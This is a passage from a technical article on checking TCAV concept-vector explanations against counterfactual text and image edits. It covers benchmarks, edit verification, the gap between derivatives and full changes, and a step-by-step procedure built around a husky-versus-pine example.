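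They trained language models to predict the star rating, measured how each edit changed the prediction, and checked whether explanation methods could predict that change. One measure was the cosine distance between the predicted and actual changes, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when their directions are unrelated. For the language model BERT, TCAV's distance was 1.00, the same as for random guesses. A simple baseline, which looked up another review with the desired combination of opinions, had a distance of 0.61.

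The result says little about confounding, because the comparison didn't tell TCAV which way the edit went. Making the food better and making it worse have opposite effects, $e$ and $-e$, but the derivative $v$ along the food CAV is about the same for both. The average distance is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \cos(v, e)) + (1 + \cos(v, e))\big] = 1$$

however accurate the CAV is. If the test contained equal numbers of edits in each direction, TCAV was bound to look random. Abraham and colleagues point out that it lacked this information, but leave open why it did so badly. A method that removes a concept's directions from the activations lacked it too and scored 0.59. It can get the direction from the text, because removing praise lowers the prediction and removing a complaint raises it. A fairer test of TCAV would reverse the derivative for edits that make the opinion worse.

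A successor, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), replaces the human editors with a language model. The researchers wrote explicit rules for how concepts influence each other, such as how gender affects education in a set of job applications. GPT-4o then wrote a text for each combination of concepts. To change a concept, the researchers reapplied the rules and had GPT-4o write a new text with the same outline and made-up author.

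These edits measure a concept's total effect, including any part that passes through other concepts. When Toker and colleagues change an applicant's gender, education may change too, because their rules make education depend on gender, and the measured effect of gender includes both changes. Similarly, if pines caused snow, the snow's influence on the network would count as part of the effect of pines. The husky analyst wants to know whether the network responds to pines themselves, and has to keep the snow fixed to find out.

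The change of definition also affected which methods did well. The best method searched for an existing text that resembled the original but had the new concept value, and it ordered pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time. Asking a language model to edit the text gave the correct order only 49% of the time, about as good as guessing. Language-model edits had been the better method on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that this was because people had written the reference edits for those reviews, and language models imitate such edits well. An edited text can therefore look right to a reader without matching the change that the benchmark defines.

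TCAV appeared in this benchmark only as part of ConceptSHAP, a method that divides credit among several concept vectors. Toker and colleagues list ConceptSHAP's top three concepts for two examples, and in each, only one of the three was among the true top three. These results don't show whether the errors came from the vectors or from the division of credit.

### Editing photographs with current tools

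Recent image editors can change a real photograph from a written instruction, and they are cheap enough to use on hundreds of pictures. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 5,079 attempts to change one object or attribute with Qwen-Image-3.0, at a total cost of about 643 yuan. It counts 4,396 of the attempts as successful.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) use a language model to run the whole investigation. It proposes an attribute that a network might rely on, generates or edits images to test this hypothesis, and revises the hypothesis if the scores don't fit. In one case, it first concluded that a network relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. Only new images showed that the high scores went with a child playing with the bear. Such play is common in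 educational settings, so the two concepts were easy to confuse, as with pine and snow.

To test the system, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies by combining an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when, for example, the background is wrong. A similar benchmark would be useful for testing CAVs, but these models don't suit TCAV because the second detector makes a yes-or-no decision, so a very small step in the activations usually has no effect.

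Other work checks whether an edit changed only what it should. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) edits the part of a picture that a vision-language model cites as evidence for its answer, such as the strings of a racket. A program finds the target object, outlines it, and aligns the edited picture with the original. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed. About 20% of the failed edits pass after one retry, and Ding and colleagues drop the rest.

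A limit of 30% would be too loose for the husky test, since an editor could whiten a quarter of the background and pass. Snow on the branches of the new pine would also pass, because it lies inside the outline. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes a check on concepts instead of pixels. For each edit, a language model writes roughly five yes-or-no questions, some about facts that should have changed and some about facts that should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited picture, and one wrong answer is enough to reject the edit. For the husky photographs, the questions would include "Is there snow on the ground?"

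A third option is to run classifiers for the target and other attributes before and after the edit and compare how much their scores change, as *CASL* (2026) proposes. But the classifiers can be confounded too. A snow classifier trained on pictures of snowy pines may give a higher snow score whenever a pine appears.

Some editors are unsuitable by design. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator that switches concepts on and off while preserving the correlations between features. This makes the pictures realistic, but it may also add the snow that the analyst wants to keep out.

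### When a derivative and a full change differ

A TCAV score and an edit can disagree even if the CAV is perfect and the edit changes nothing but pines. The derivative describes a tiny step, and adding a whole tree is a large one. Let $p$ be the pine coordinate, which is 0 without a pine and 1 with one, and consider two networks:

- The husky output contains $\max(0,\ p - 0.5)$. At $p = 0$ the derivative is zero, so the TCAV score is 0, but adding a pine raises the output by 0.5.
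- The husky output contains $p(1 - p)$. At $p = 0$ the derivative is 1, so the TCAV score is 1.0, but adding a pine leaves the output where it was.

The result also depends on which output is measured. TCAV uses the raw class score, while many editing experiments record the probability. With two classes, increasing one class's lead in raw score from 0 to 1 raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but increasing the lead from 6 to 7 adds less than 0.2 percentage points. Adding pines could even raise the husky score while lowering the husky probability, if it raised the wolf score more.

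Pfau and colleagues compared derivatives with measured changes in the predictions of a network that detects cancer in images of lymph nodes. They had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training data so that the network would learn to use contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded the change in the prediction. In an early layer, the derivative along the CAV ordered pairs of images correctly by sensitivity only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A step of fixed length along the same CAV gave the correct order 92% of the time. In three later layers, the derivative was correct 68 to 70% of the time and the step 83 to 91%.

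Both measures used the same CAV, so confounding in the examples can't explain the gap between them. Pfau and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's nonlinearity, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The average change in output grew in proportion to the length of the step, from 0.00002 at a length of 0.1 to 0.002 at a length of 10, and even the shortest step ordered 81% of the pairs correctly. The choice of output may account for some of the rest. They measured both the step's effect and the true change in probabilities, but describe TCAV's measure as the cosine similarity between the gradient and the CAV, which ignores the gradient's size.

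A concept may also move the activations in different directions in different images. Pfau and colleagues tested this by changing the texture of clothes in small pictures. By their measure, the best single direction captured only 24 to 44% of the resulting changes in the activations, depending on the layer. Even a CAV computed from perfect pairs can't represent such a concept well.

### A procedure for the husky analyst

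Suppose that the analyst has balanced her examples for snow and obtained a controlled TCAV score. She can check it in five steps.

1. **Choose the photographs.** She takes a random sample of the husky photographs that the TCAV score counted, so that both results describe the same pictures. If few of them lack snow, she adds more that do and reports them separately.
2. **Edit them.** She adds a pine where there is none and removes the pines where there are some. She also makes a control version of each photograph with a boulder of similar size in the same place, because any new object might change the output by covering part of the scene. The original should go through the editor as well. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), for example, Gemini reproduces existing photographs with the same background, lighting and camera angle. Any traces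 that the software leaves will then be in every version.
3. **Verify the edits.** Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test labels the snow, people and other listed concepts in every version. The analyst discards pairs in which any of these changed, and counts how many she discards with and without snow. If most of the failures are snowless scenes, the remaining pairs say little about such scenes.
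4. **Measure the change.** For each pair she records the change in the raw husky score and in the probability, then calculates the average, its standard error, and the share of pairs in which the score rose. She does the same for the boulders.
5. **Compare.** She sets the average change beside the average directional derivative, and the share of increases beside the TCAV score.

The third step can change the result. Suppose the network responds to snow but not to pines, and the editor whitens the ground in 15 of 100 snowless photographs when it adds a pine. The average husky output then rises by 0.15 times the effect of snow, which is more than four standard errors above zero. Removing those 15 pairs brings the average change to zero.

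If the controlled score and the edits disagree, the pattern suggests where to look:

| Controlled score | Effect of adding pines | Possible reasons | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | An unlabelled concept still differs between the example sets; the response cancels out over a full change | Use pine photographs from another source; take longer steps along the CAV |
| Near 0.5 | Clear increase | The edit changed something else; the CAV is too noisy; the network responds only to a whole tree | Inspect the pairs with the largest changes; collect more examples; take longer steps |
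| High | Clear decrease | The CAV still contains another concept; the output was a probability and another class gained more | Sort images along the CAV again; compare raw scores |

Entanglement alone does not necessarily cause a disagreement, because it means that adding a pine raises the husky output unless the later layers cancel the overlap.

If the edits have passed the checks, the analyst should base her answer on them, since they change the pines themselves. She might report that adding a pine changed the husky score by 0.01 on average, with a margin of error of 0.04, in photographs with and without snow. She should also report the TCAV score, the layer and the list of balanced concepts. If the two results still disagree after further checks, she should report both and say that the TCAV score does not establish an influence of pines. If too few edits pass, she has no independent check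 and can say only that the TCAV result persisted after she balanced the concepts on her list.
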